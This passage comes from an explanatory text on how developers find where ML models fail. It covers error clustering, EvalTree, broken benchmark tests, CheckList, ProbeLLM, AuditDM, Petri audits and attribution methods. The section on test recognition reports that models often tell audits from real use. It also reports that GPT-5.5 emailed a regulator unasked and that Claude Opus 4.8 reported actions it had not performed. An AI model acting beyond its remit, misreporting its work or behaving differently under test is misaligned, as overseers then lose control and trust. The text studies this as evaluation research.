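| PlaneSpot groups | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino groups | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino clearly helped, but PlaneSpot's advantage over random mistakes was not statistically significant. People who looked at unsorted mistakes were right about a third of the time, so a developer without a special tool can still learn something by looking through a model's errors.

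The study's most useful result is that a group's coherence, meaning how well a single description covers its pictures, had almost no relation to whether the hypothesis was correct. Developers of these algorithms had often treated coherence as a sign of success. The correlation between the number of photographs that fitted a description and the correctness of the hypothesis was 0.06, where 1 would be a perfect relation. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted, 60% of hypotheses were correct, against 61% for all hypotheses based on the two algorithms.

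Suppose a model detects 80% of all giraffes and also 80% of giraffes beside trees. In 200 photographs of giraffes beside trees, it will miss 40, and an algorithm that looks for errors may put 20 of those misses in one group. Someone who sees only this group will notice the trees and wrongly conclude that they confuse the model. Every picture in the group does show a giraffe beside a tree, but the group leaves out the 160 giraffes beside trees that the model detected.

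Participants also disagreed with each other. For 75% of the groups the algorithms produced, at least one of the three people described something different from the others, and for 30% all three descriptions differed. A team that asks only one engineer to describe such a group may therefore act on an answer that other engineers would not give.

The study is small, and its participants were students looking at familiar objects, so doctors reading X-rays might do better or worse. Some of its verdicts on whether a hypothesis was correct are also uncertain. With only 15 photographs, a measured accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 25 points, which is larger than the gap that decided the verdict. The newer comparisons by Zhang and Konforti don't settle the matter, because they score algorithms against known groups and don't involve people forming hypotheses.

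### Checking a description against every case that fits

A developer can easily avoid the giraffe mistake by collecting all the cases that match a description, including those the model got right. Yang and colleagues call this semantic data slicing and built a tool for it, SemSlicer. Suppose a developer suspects that a filter for toxic comments wrongly flags harmless ones about Muslims. A search for "muslim" or "islam" misses comments that mention only Saudi Arabia or Turkey. With SemSlicer, the developer enters the word "Muslim", and the tool turns it into a yes-or-no question. A strong language model can answer the question for eight sample comments, and a cheaper model then uses these as examples to label the whole dataset. The developer can then compare the filter's accuracy on the "yes" comments with its accuracy on all comments.

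The researchers compared SemSlicer's groups with 26 groups that already had labels. They used the F1 score, which reaches 100% only when a method finds every right case and no wrong ones. The average was 72% when the tool ran automatically and 76% when a person helped to word the question. Scores ranged from 97% for book reviews to 30% for comments about men. Some of the apparent mistakes were errors in the existing labels. Of 40 comments that SemSlicer seemed to have included wrongly, the researchers decided that 24 did belong in the group.

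SemSlicer's moderate accuracy in sorting comments was enough to find the groups where the model fails. The model was significantly less accurate on seven of the 26 groups than on the dataset as a whole. Using SemSlicer's versions of the groups revealed all seven and wrongly flagged one other. A few misplaced comments shrink the difference in accuracy between a group and the whole dataset, but they seldom hide it. Labelling 6,000 comments cost between $0.26 and $9.56 per group, compared with an estimated $432 for human labellers.

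A description can also differ from what its author had in mind. One researcher who tried SemSlicer asked for texts about gender and received many that merely contained "he" or "she". The researcher realized only after reading the results that they had wanted texts about an imbalance of power.

### A tree of abilities for language models

Grouping test questions for language models also requires deciding how broad each group should be. "Mathematics" is too vague to act on, while "triangles with a 40-degree angle" may cover only two questions. *EVALTREE* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by arranging a benchmark's questions in a tree, with broad abilities at the top and single questions at the bottom.

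1. A language model reads each question and writes down the ability it requires, without mentioning details of the question.
2. An embedding model turns each of these descriptions into a list of numbers.
3. A clustering program divides the questions into groups, choosing the number of groups that separates them best. It divides each group again in the same way until only single questions remain.
4. Working upwards from the questions, a language model names each group by summarising the names of the groups it contains.

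Using the model's accuracy on each group, the algorithm searches for weaknesses from the top down. It reports a group as a weakness if a statistical test shows that accuracy is significantly below a user-chosen threshold τ, both for the group as a whole and for each of its sufficiently large subgroups. Otherwise it repeats the check on the subgroups, stopping where too few questions remain. For example, if a model is poor at algebra overall but good at basic arithmetic operations, the algorithm does not report "algebra" but may report the subgroup "abstract algebra".

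Zeng and colleagues applied this to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and MATH, a set of competition problems. The model solved 75.1% of problems about counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those requiring trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships.

The researchers compared EvalTree with two other methods. In TextDiff, a language model sees some questions that the tested model solved and some that it failed, and describes how they differ. QualEval has a language model draw up a fixed number of abilities, such as 20, and then assigns the questions to them. The researchers used one part of a benchmark to find weaknesses and a second part to check them. On the second part, models did worst on the weaknesses that EvalTree had identified, both in mathematics and in ordinary conversations with users.

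That comparison cannot reveal weaknesses that all three methods missed, so the researchers also invented test results for an imaginary model with ten known weaknesses. At most list lengths, EvalTree's list of weaknesses matched the true list better than TextDiff's or QualEval's did at any length. Producing 20 weaknesses for MATH cost about 20 times as much in language-model use with TextDiff as with EvalTree, and about eight times as much with QualEval.

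The researchers then had a language model write new practice problems, some about mathematical reasoning in general and others about the weaknesses EvalTree had found, and trained separate copies of Llama 3.1 8B on equal amounts of each. The gain in MATH score from the targeted problems was 2.5 times the gain from the general ones. A similar experiment with a programming model also favoured EvalTree. Both models were small by current standards, and Zeng and colleagues describe the experiments as a proof of concept. Still, training on these weaknesses would hardly have helped if they were accidents of the test.

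### Small groups and many tests

EvalTree uses a statistical test to calculate how likely the model would be to score as low as it did on a group of questions if its true accuracy were equal to the threshold. If the threshold is 60% and the model gets half the questions in a group right, the evidence that its true accuracy is below 60% is stronger when the group has more questions.

| Correct answers | Probability of a score this low or lower if true accuracy is 60% |
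|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 0.37 |
| 25 of 50 | 0.10 |
| 50 of 100 | 0.03 |
| 100 of 200 | 0.003 |

The measured accuracy is 50% in every row, but larger groups give stronger evidence of a weakness. A model with no weakness would do as badly as 25 of 50 correct about one time in ten, so that result is weak evidence of a weakness. It would do as badly as 100 of 200 about three times in a thousand.

However, a tree contains many groups, and each additional test is another chance for error. Suppose the model's true accuracy is exactly 60% on all of 200 groups. Tests at the usual 5% level will produce about 200 × 0.05 = 10 false findings of weakness. If each group has 50 questions, the model will typically score around 41% on the lowest-scoring group. A developer who looked only at that group would see a gap of 19 points.

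The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 200 tests, a group counts as a weakness only if its probability is below 0.05 / 200 = 0.00025. Getting 100 of 200 cases right is then no longer bad enough, and the model would have to get about 95 or fewer right. This makes any false alarm unlikely, but it also misses real weaknesses. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported weaknesses. It sorts the probabilities from smallest to largest and finds the last one, at position *k*, that is no larger than *k*/200 × 0.05. Every group up to that position counts as a weakness. A probability of 0.003 passes if at least 12 groups have results that extreme.

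Zeng and colleagues do not correct for the number of tests, and suggest that users allow for it when they choose the threshold τ. That is a weak safeguard, since few users will know how far to move it. A better method is the one they used to compare the algorithms, which finds the weak groups in one part of the data and measures them again in another. A group that scored 41% by bad luck will probably return to about 60% on new questions. Splitting the data leaves fewer questions in each part, so small weak groups become harder to detect. The second measurement can confirm that the model fails on a group, but finding out why requires experiments.

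### When the test is wrong

A low score on a group can also mean that the test is faulty. Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In a group about inclusive and ethical communication, GPT-4 ranked well below much weaker models such as Alpaca 13B. Many requests in this group were toxic. GPT-4 had refused them, and voters tended to prefer the models that complied. EvalTree had correctly found a low-scoring group, but the scores reflected the voters' preferences rather than a lack of ability.

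Faulty test items are especially common among the cases a strong model fails. If 5% of a test's items reject correct answers, those items can account for at most 10% of the failures of a model with 50% accuracy, but they could account for half the failures of a model with 90% accuracy. Groups found among a strong model's failures may therefore reflect faults in the test rather than weaknesses in the model.

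SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, shows how large this effect can be. Its tasks come from open-source projects, and automatic tests check whether a model's change to the code is correct. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models often failed, just over a quarter of the benchmark. According to Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026), 59.4% of them were flawed. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular function names that the instructions did not mention, and in 18.8% they checked for features the instructions did not include, so a solution that followed the instructions could still fail.

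These percentages imply that about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, were faulty. In a hypothetical group of 40 tasks, a model that solves 20 has an accuracy of 50%, which looks like a weakness. But if 12 of the 20 failures are due to faulty tests, the model has solved 20 of 28 valid tasks, or 71%. Checking only the failures biases this correction, because removing failed tasks can only raise the score, so the auditor also has to check a sample of the tasks the model passed.

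A pass can also be misleading if the task was in the model's training data. The same audit found that leading models could reproduce the original programmers' fixes, which suggests that this had happened. A model that has memorized a fix has also memorized the function names that the faulty tests require. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) therefore recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. Models that had solved about 70% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified solved only about 23% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro.

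Within eight months, the best pass rate on those 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, leaving about 144 unsolved. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro as well, this time with an automated process that examines the models' attempts, the information about each task and the records of what went wrong, and flags tasks that are probably faulty. The unsolved tasks are few enough for people to read every one before they call any group of them a weakness.

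## Searching for failures that no existing test contains

Sorting old test results, by hand or with a tool such as EvalTree, reveals a weakness only if the test contains cases that trigger it. A benchmark covers the difficulties its writers thought of and perhaps a few they included by accident. For example, the usual test did not reveal the shortcut in the copies of BERT.

An automated search generates new test cases, runs the model on each one, checks the answer, and uses the results so far to select the next cases. Someone still has to establish the right answers to the generated questions and decide when to stop the search.

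### Filling in a grid by hand

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proposed CheckList, a systematic way for people to write new test cases. CheckList is a grid whose rows are abilities, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and whose columns are three types of test. The tester tries to fill every cell. The table shows one example of each type, with the failure rate of Google's commercial service for judging whether a text is positive or negative.

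| Type of test | Example | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality: simple cases with a known answer | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" should not count as negative | 90.4% |
| Invariance: a change that should not affect the answer | Replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation: a change that should move the answer one way at most | Adding "You are lame" should not make a tweet more positive | 34.6% |

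Templates produce the cases in bulk. A sentence with blanks for a negation, a positive verb and a thing gives "I didn't love the food" and "I can't say I like the flight". Five negations, ten verbs and twenty things would give 1,000 sentences, and the tester knows all of them are negative. The other two types don't need a known answer, because the tester only compares the model's answers before and after the change.

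RoBERTa, one of the models tested, scored 91.3% on a standard test of whether two questions mean the same thing, but it failed every case in which the order of a comparison should not matter, such as "Are tigers heavier than insects?" and "What is heavier, insects or tigers?" In a user study, people with CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs. The models date from 2019, and current ones would do much better on these sentences. The method's main limit is still that a person has to think of each row. Ribeiro and colleagues describe their list of abilities as only a starting point.

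### ProbeLLM

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to write the tests in *PROBELLM*. They want to find failure modes, which are recurring patterns of error, because a developer learns little from isolated mistakes.

1. **Start from known failures.** The program runs the target model on benchmark questions until it has collected some wrong answers. These become the starting points of a tree of test cases.
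2. **Choose where to search.** The program chooses between a broad search for new topics and a local search around one question. It then picks an existing test case to build on.
3. **Write a question and its answer.** In the broad search, a language model called the generator sees representative questions from the topics covered so far and writes one on a different topic. In the local search, it varies a single question, for instance by replacing a name or a property. It can run Python code and search the web to work out the right answer.
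4. **Test the target.** Another language model compares the target's answer with the reference answer, and the program updates its counts.
5. **Group the failures.** A language model describes what went wrong in each case. The program clusters the cases by question and error together, so that two mathematics questions with different kinds of mistake can end up in different groups.

In step 2, the program picks the test case *v* with the highest value of

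E(*v*)/N(*v*) + β √(ln N(*u*) / N(*v*)),

where N(*v*) is the number of new tests it has already built on *v*, E(*v*) is how many of those the target failed, and N(*u*) is the same count for the test case *u* one level up in the tree. The constant β sets how strongly the program favours neglected cases. Suppose β is 0.5 and N(*u*) is 50. A case with 12 failures in 20 tests scores 0.82, while a case with one failure in three tests scores 0.90, so the program tries the second case again. If the target passes the next five tests there, that case's score falls to 0.48 and the program goes back to the more productive one.

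A language model names each group from its most typical failures, some failures at its edge and the nearest questions that the target model answered correctly. The correct answers help prevent overly broad descriptions, such as blaming trees for missed giraffes, but a few such cases are not enough to estimate an error rate. One resulting description concerns database design. When asked for a library catalogue that stores each fact once, a model created a table of authors but also left the author's name in the table of books, so correcting a name in one table could make the two disagree.

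Huang and colleagues tested 12 models, giving each 100 new tests from each of five benchmarks. GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, failed 31% to 46% of the tests, depending on the benchmark. These figures say little about how often it fails in ordinary use, because the program deliberately returns to places where the model has failed. For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers compared three methods:

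| Method | Share of generated questions that Llama 3.1 8B failed | Share of cases that fitted no group |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR, designed for a different purpose | 35–46% | 77% |
| AutoDetect, which writes harder questions on topics the model has failed | 38–67% | 61% |
| ProbeLLM | 71–90% | 37% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failures on existing benchmark questions formed two groups, while its failures on ProbeLLM's questions formed 11. Part of that increase may come from the method itself, because a local search generates many variations of one question, and a clustering program easily groups them together.

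### Checking answers that a model wrote

ProbeLLM depends on the generator's reference answers. Five annotators with a background in computer science judged 93.6% of the reference answers they checked to be correct, and they always agreed with the automatic comparison of answers. Huang and colleagues do not state how many cases the annotators checked.

Wrong reference answers, like faulty benchmark items, matter most for strong models. GPT-5.2 failed 29% of its tests in one experiment. If 6.4% of the reference answers were wrong and GPT-5.2 had answered those questions correctly, more than a fifth of its apparent failures would be due to wrong references.

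The failure rate also depends on which model writes the tests. GPT-5.2 failed 32% of the tests written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 46% of those written by Llama 3.3 70B, a weaker model. Llama may have written harder questions, but it seems at least as likely that it got more of its own reference answers wrong. A team that sees a high failure rate should therefore read some of the questions before trusting it.

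### AuditDM

*Differences That Matter* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) introduces AuditDM, which trains a model called the auditor to write questions that expose weaknesses in models that answer questions about images. Training changes the auditor's parameters until it has learned what is difficult for the target, whereas ProbeLLM keeps a record of past tests and searches it.

The auditor is a copy of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. Given a photograph, it can write a difficult question, a caption from which an image generator makes a new picture, or an instruction for editing the photograph. The target then answers a question about the picture, and so do several other models. The auditor earns a reward *s* of 1 if the target's answer differs in meaning from theirs, and 0 otherwise. Training compares each attempt with the others in its group:

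advantage = (*s* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If two of eight attempts produce a disagreement, each of those two has an advantage of about 1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. Training adjusts the auditor's parameters to make attempts like the successful two more likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the advantages are zero, so the auditor learns nothing from that group. The researchers trained the auditor for 1,000 steps.

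They then tested PaliGemma 2 3B, another small Google model, with 20,000 generated pairs of image and question. The trained auditor exposed an error in 91.1% of attempts. The same auditor model without this training, given only a prompt asking for difficult cases, exposed one in 21.4%. For this comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 supplied the right answers, and people checked the cases where their answers differed.

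During training, however, the right answer is whatever the other models agree on. Liu and colleagues assume that if several models agree, the question makes sense, and that the target is rarely right when all the others are wrong. They checked 1,000 disagreements by hand and found that the target had really failed in 81.3% of them. In 11.5% the question was ambiguous and both answers were acceptable, and in 7.2% nobody could have answered the question from the picture.

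That result is hard to reconcile with the 91.1%. The hand check covered only cases where the target disagreed with the other models, and these should contain a higher share of real failures than all attempts together. Gemini and GPT-5 may sometimes have agreed on one reading of an ambiguous question, so that an equally good answer from the target counted as an error. The hand check is the more reliable measure, and the trained auditor is still far ahead on it.

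Some of the weaknesses would have been hard to guess from benchmark scores. The 3-billion-parameter (3B) model had more trouble than the 28B version with reading clocks, comparing sizes and knowledge of the world. But the 28B model was worse at counting and recognising colours, and it more often described things that were not in the picture. Small edits to objects irrelevant to the question sometimes changed the 28B model's answer while the 3B model's answer stayed correct.

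Retraining gives further evidence that the failures are real. Gemma 3 4B scored 67.6% on MMBench, a test of image understanding, and 75.0% after training on AuditDM's examples. Training on the same images with ordinary generated questions raised the score only to 69.6%. AuditDM takes a lot of computing, though. Training the auditor took 29 hours on 16 H100 processors, and generating the examples took another 63 hours. By contrast, ProbeLLM's average cost per test was below ten cents.

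### Reusing an answer that is already known

A generated test can also reuse the answer from an existing test, as CheckList's invariance tests do. *Beyond Static Rules* (Wang, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to test models that turn English questions into database queries. Its program, SAGE, starts only with questions that the tested model answers correctly. A language model proposes what might cause the tested model to fail, then rewords the question or renames parts of the database so that the correct result stays the same. SAGE checks that the meaning has not changed, then runs the tested model's query and compares the result with the known one.

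SAGE keeps a list of the weaknesses it finds and uses it to write new tests. On BIRD, a benchmark of realistic databases, its rewordings caused three models to fail an average of 77% of the questions they had originally answered correctly. A version limited to a fixed list of weaknesses from human experts reached 51%. Both versions could try several rewordings of each question, so these figures are not the share of all rewordings that cause errors. The approach also relies on checking that each rewording keeps the question's meaning, and the same model, Qwen3-32B, both wrote and checked the rewordings.

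### Test conversations and their seeds

A single question can't show whether a model will misreport its work after an hour of programming. Petri, an automated auditing tool, tests for such behaviour in long conversations. According to *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026), AI companies and outside evaluators increasingly use tools like Petri to test models before release.

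A Petri audit begins with a seed instruction, a short description of what to test, such as whether a programming assistant admits that it skipped a check. A language model acting as the auditor invents a situation and plays everyone and everything in it except the target model. If the target tries to open a file, the auditor makes up the contents. The auditor can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. At the end, a judge model reads the conversation and scores it from 1 to 10 on several kinds of behaviour. There is usually no single right answer, so the scores depend on how the judge interprets its instructions.

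Petri 2.0 came with 181 seeds. The auditor can fill in the details of a seed in many ways, but it seldom leaves the subject, and some developers don't want it to. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) instructs its auditor to follow the seed "literally and strictly". This makes audits easier to compare but reduces the chance of finding something nobody asked about. Repeating seeds doesn't widen the range much either. *AuditBench* (2026), a study of auditing methods on models with planted faults, ran 106 seeds three times each, so its roughly 318 conversations per model came from only 106 starting ideas.

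A model's score also depends on the mix of seeds. If ten out of 100 seeds concern flattery and a model flatters in all ten, it has failed 10% of the audits. Adding ten more seeds about flattery would raise the figure to 18% without any change in the model. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) notes that Petri began as a tool for exploration and that others later extended it to measure how often a behaviour occurs. Measuring frequency requires seeds that match the situations the model will meet, which is the same problem as setting the shares of rainy nights and fine days for a driving system.

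### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so good behaviour in an audit does not guarantee good behaviour in use. Ahlqvist and colleagues measured how easily models can tell audits from real use. They showed each target model one conversation from a Petri audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. A model that could not tell them apart would choose the audit half the time.

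The researchers also tried to make the audits more realistic. Before each step, the auditor drafted several versions of it, revised them in response to criticism from a copy of the target, and kept the one that the copy rated most like real use.

| Target model | Chose the ordinary audit as more realistic | Chose the revised audit as more realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
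| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

All four models could usually pick out the audit, even after revision, but this does not show that they were thinking about tests during the audits. Ahlqvist and colleagues regard the comparison as closer to an upper limit on awareness, and a model's unprompted remarks about being tested as a lower limit. Audits also tend to involve more dramatic events than ordinary conversations, so a model might identify them by subject alone.

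The models behaved differently in the revised audits. GPT-5.5 had sometimes taken drastic steps that nobody requested, such as emailing a regulator, when it found documented wrongdoing, received a blunt order to stop and could not reach any human. The revised audits no longer contained this combination, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns within the organisation. Claude Opus 4.8 more often reported actions it had not performed, because the revised audits included longer tasks with more to report. Since the situations changed along with the realism, these results do not show whether recognising a test caused any of the original behaviour. However, auditing models in different situations can produce quite different lists of weaknesses.

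### When to stop

ProbeLLM stops when it has run a set number of tests or found a set number of failures. Neither limit indicates how many kinds of failure remain. Huang and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that a long enough search will concentrate on the topics where the target fails most often. Such a search could still miss a rare but dangerous kind of failure.

Software inspectors have long used an estimate called capture–recapture, which biologists developed for counting animals. Suppose two independent searches find 20 and 15 types of failure, and ten types appear on both lists. The second search found ten of the first search's 20, or half. If it finds half of all failure types, its 15 must be half of about 30. In general,

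estimated total = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m* = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of types that each search found and *m* is the number they have in common. The two lists together contain 25 different types, so about five remain undiscovered. With numbers this small, the estimate has a margin of error of about seven even if its assumptions hold.

This estimate assumes that the searches are independent and that all types of failure are about equally easy to find. Language models trained on similar text will probably produce similar tests, and two runs of one program may also share seeds and prompts. Suppose a model has 60 types of failure, but 30 of them involve situations that neither search would ever try. If the searches independently find 20 and 15 of the other 30, they will have about 20 × 15 / 30 = 10 in common, and the estimate will again be 30, half the true number. The overlap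 is larger than it would be if both searches could find all 60 types, and a larger overlap lowers the estimate.

There is some indirect evidence for shared blind spots. Wang and colleagues found that a list of weaknesses from one model helped SAGE find failures in others, so different models have weaknesses in common. A generator that shares a weakness with its target may write the wrong reference answer and count the target's mistake as correct. AuditDM gives no reward for a question that the target and all the other models get wrong in the same way. These experiments do not measure how much two searches by different language models typically overlap.

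Different kinds of searches, such as a CheckList grid written by people and a ProbeLLM run, are less likely to miss the same failures. But if they concentrate on different areas, their results will overlap too little and the estimate will be too high. The estimate also depends on when two descriptions count as the same type. If a strict reader matches only six types across the two lists instead of ten, the estimate rises from 30 to 50.

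Treating the result as a minimum is safest when similar language models do the searching. A team with these two lists could report 25 known types of failure and probably at least five more. Before stopping, the team would do better to try new seeds or ask outsiders for ideas than to run the same search a third time.

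## Tracing a wrong answer back to parts of the input

To correct a wrong answer, a developer needs to know which part of the input caused it. With some models, people can read this directly. In the mid-1990s, a large medical project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One model consisted of readable rules, including one that gave patients with asthma a lower risk of dying. As Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), the rule reflected a true pattern in the records. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Sending them home because of this rule would have put them in danger.

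The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which scores each patient by adding up weighted inputs. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing gives 0.5. The project still chose logistic regression. The neural networks had almost certainly learned the asthma pattern too, and the researchers knew how to remove it, for instance by retraining without asthma patients, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. In the logistic regression, the researchers could see the negative weight for asthma and change it.

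### Models that people can read

Caruana and colleagues later returned to the pneumonia data with a more accurate kind of readable model:

g(E[*y*]) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ).

The left side is the logarithm of the predicted odds of dying, and β₀ is the baseline. Each *f*ⱼ is a curve for one property of the patient, such as age, and each *f*ᵢⱼ covers a pair of properties, such as age and cancer. A doctor can view each term as a graph. A term that adds 1 to the total multiplies the predicted odds of dying by about 2.7.

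The pneumonia model had 56 terms, and the asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. A doctor can set that term to zero or redraw its graph. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because these patients too received earlier or more intensive care. Nobody on the 1990s project had noticed either pattern. The heart rate graph showed that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because the people who compiled the records had entered every normal rate as 0.

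The researchers compared accuracy on these data and on a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | Readable | AUC, pneumonia | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Curves for single properties | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Curves and pairs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest, which combines many decision trees | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
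| LogitBoost, which combines many simple models | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

Making this model readable sacrificed almost no accuracy. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, reports that it also matched the best neural networks its developers had trained on the pneumonia data in the 1990s. In other cases, the readable model is less accurate. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* describes an insurance company that chose a set of rules over a more accurate neural network because its staff could relate to the rules.

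A readable model also has limits. The one for returning patients has more than 4,000 terms, too many to check one by one, so Caruana and colleagues show doctors only the terms that matter most for a particular patient. The terms describe correlations, not causes, and they change if the model is retrained without one of the properties. If a developer deleted the asthma column, the retrained model might recover part of the same pattern from the wheezing column. Setting the asthma term to zero without retraining avoids this.

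The argument for readable models is strongest when each input is meaningful by itself. Caruana (2017) argued in a talk that an expert must be able to understand and edit a medical model before anyone uses it on patients, however accurate it is on test data. But a doctor would learn nothing from a curve showing how the brightness of a single pixel affects a model's output, and a model that only added up such curves would recognise very little. Developers of image and language models therefore usually train an opaque model and try to explain its answers afterwards. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who builds readable models, objects in Nautilus that a complex model can be explained in many ways: "Do you just pick the one you ‘want’ to be correct?" A readable model avoids that problem because the model itself is the explanation.

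### Removing a part or measuring a slope

An attribution is a score for how much each part of an input contributed to an output. The most direct way to get one is occlusion, which means covering one part of the input and running the model again:

attribution of part *i* = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without part *i*).

Occlusion is a black-box method, but it can be slow. A photograph divided into a 14 × 14 grid of patches needs 197 runs, one for the original and one for each covered patch. The developer also has to decide what to cover the patches with. If the model wasn't trained on images with grey squares, for example, its output may change because of the square itself rather than what it hides.

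The gradient is the slope of the output with respect to each input number, so it measures how much the output would change if that number changed slightly. This is a white-box method, since the calculation runs backwards through the network's parameters, but a single backward pass covers every pixel. A common attribution multiplies the slope by the input:

*a*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ × ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ.

Suppose a model distinguishes wolves from huskies with the invented formula

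wolf score = 2 × snow + 0.5 × ears − 1,

where "snow" and "ears" are 1 if the photograph shows snow or pointed ears and 0 if it doesn't. A positive score means "wolf". The model receives a photograph of a husky with pointed ears, standing in snow.

| Photograph | Score | Answer | Attribution to snow | Attribution to ears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | Wolf | 2 | 0.5 |
| Snow removed | −0.5 | Husky | 0 | 0.5 |
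| Ears covered | 1 | Wolf | 2 | 0 |

The attributions correctly identify the snow as the cause of the error, and removing it corrects the answer. Occlusion gives the same scores, because removing the snow lowers the wolf score by 2 and covering the ears lowers it by 0.5. But in the photograph without snow, the attribution to snow is 0, so a developer who examined only dogs on grass would find no sign that the model relies on snow.

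The two methods can disagree when the model is not a simple sum. Suppose the score is the smaller of 1 and 2 × snow, where "snow" is now the share of the picture that snow covers. In a completely white picture, slightly less snow would make no difference, so the slope and the attribution are both 0, although removing all the snow would lower the score from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients solves this by averaging the slope along a path from a blank input *x*′ to the real one:

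*a* = (*x* − *x*′) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x* dα.

In this example, the slope is 2 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, which gives an attribution of 1. Occlusion also gives 1 here, but it fails when either of two cues is enough to produce the answer. If a model answers "wolf" whenever it detects snow or a fence, and a picture contains both, removing only one of them doesn't change the answer, so occlusion gives each a score of 0.

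### The tag in the horse pictures

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output and divides it among the units of the layer before, in proportion to what each contributed:

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) *R*ⱼ,

where *R*ⱼ is the relevance of unit *j* and *z*ᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit *i* to its activation. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and two earlier units contributed 2 and 1 to it, they receive 4 and 2. The procedure repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels, whose scores add up to the output. Displayed as colours, the scores form a heat map of the picture.

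*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) used this method to compare a deep neural network with an older kind of image classifier, called a Fisher vector classifier. On PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs, they were almost equally good at finding horses, scoring 81.6% and 80.5% respectively. The network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, but the older classifier's heat maps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag.

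When the researchers then removed the tag from a horse picture, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag had almost no effect on the neural network. Researchers had used the benchmark for nearly a decade without noticing the tags. Sorting the classifier's mistakes would not have exposed the tag directly, because the tag mostly led to right answers on the test pictures.

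People spotted the tag by looking at individual heat maps, so they did not need to group any explanations to find it. But reading heat maps one at a time is slow, and Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed a way to sort them, called spectral relevance analysis:

1. Compute a heat map for every picture of a class.
2. Shrink the heat maps to the same small size.
3. Cluster them by similarity, and check how clearly the clusters separate.
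4. Have a person look at the few clusters that result.

For the horse pictures, this produced four clusters: horses with riders, tags in upright pictures, tags in wide pictures, and hurdles or other equipment from riding competitions. Domino, the algorithm for finding weak groups, clusters cases by their content and the model's answers. Spectral relevance analysis clusters them by the parts of the picture the model used, so it can separate right answers that have different causes.

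Grouping also revealed a fault that people had missed when they looked through the neural network's heat maps for all 20 kinds of object. To make the pictures square, the developers had extended them by repeating the pixels at the edges. In aeroplane pictures this usually produced plain blue strips, and the network had learned to use the strips to recognise aeroplanes. Filling the edges differently strongly affected the network's answers.

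### Heat maps that hardly depend on the model

The evidence about the horse tag was convincing because the researchers removed the tag and the answer changed. Without such a check, a heat map can look right for the wrong reason. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests. The first replaced the parameters of a trained image classifier with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and continuing in 17 steps until nothing the model had learned was left. The second shuffled the labels of the training data and trained a new model until it had memorised more than 95% of them, though its answers to new pictures were no better than guesses. An explanation that depends on what a model has learned should change greatly in both tests.

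The plain gradient passed, as did GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from one of the network's last layers. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values during the backward pass, failed the first test because its maps stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised.

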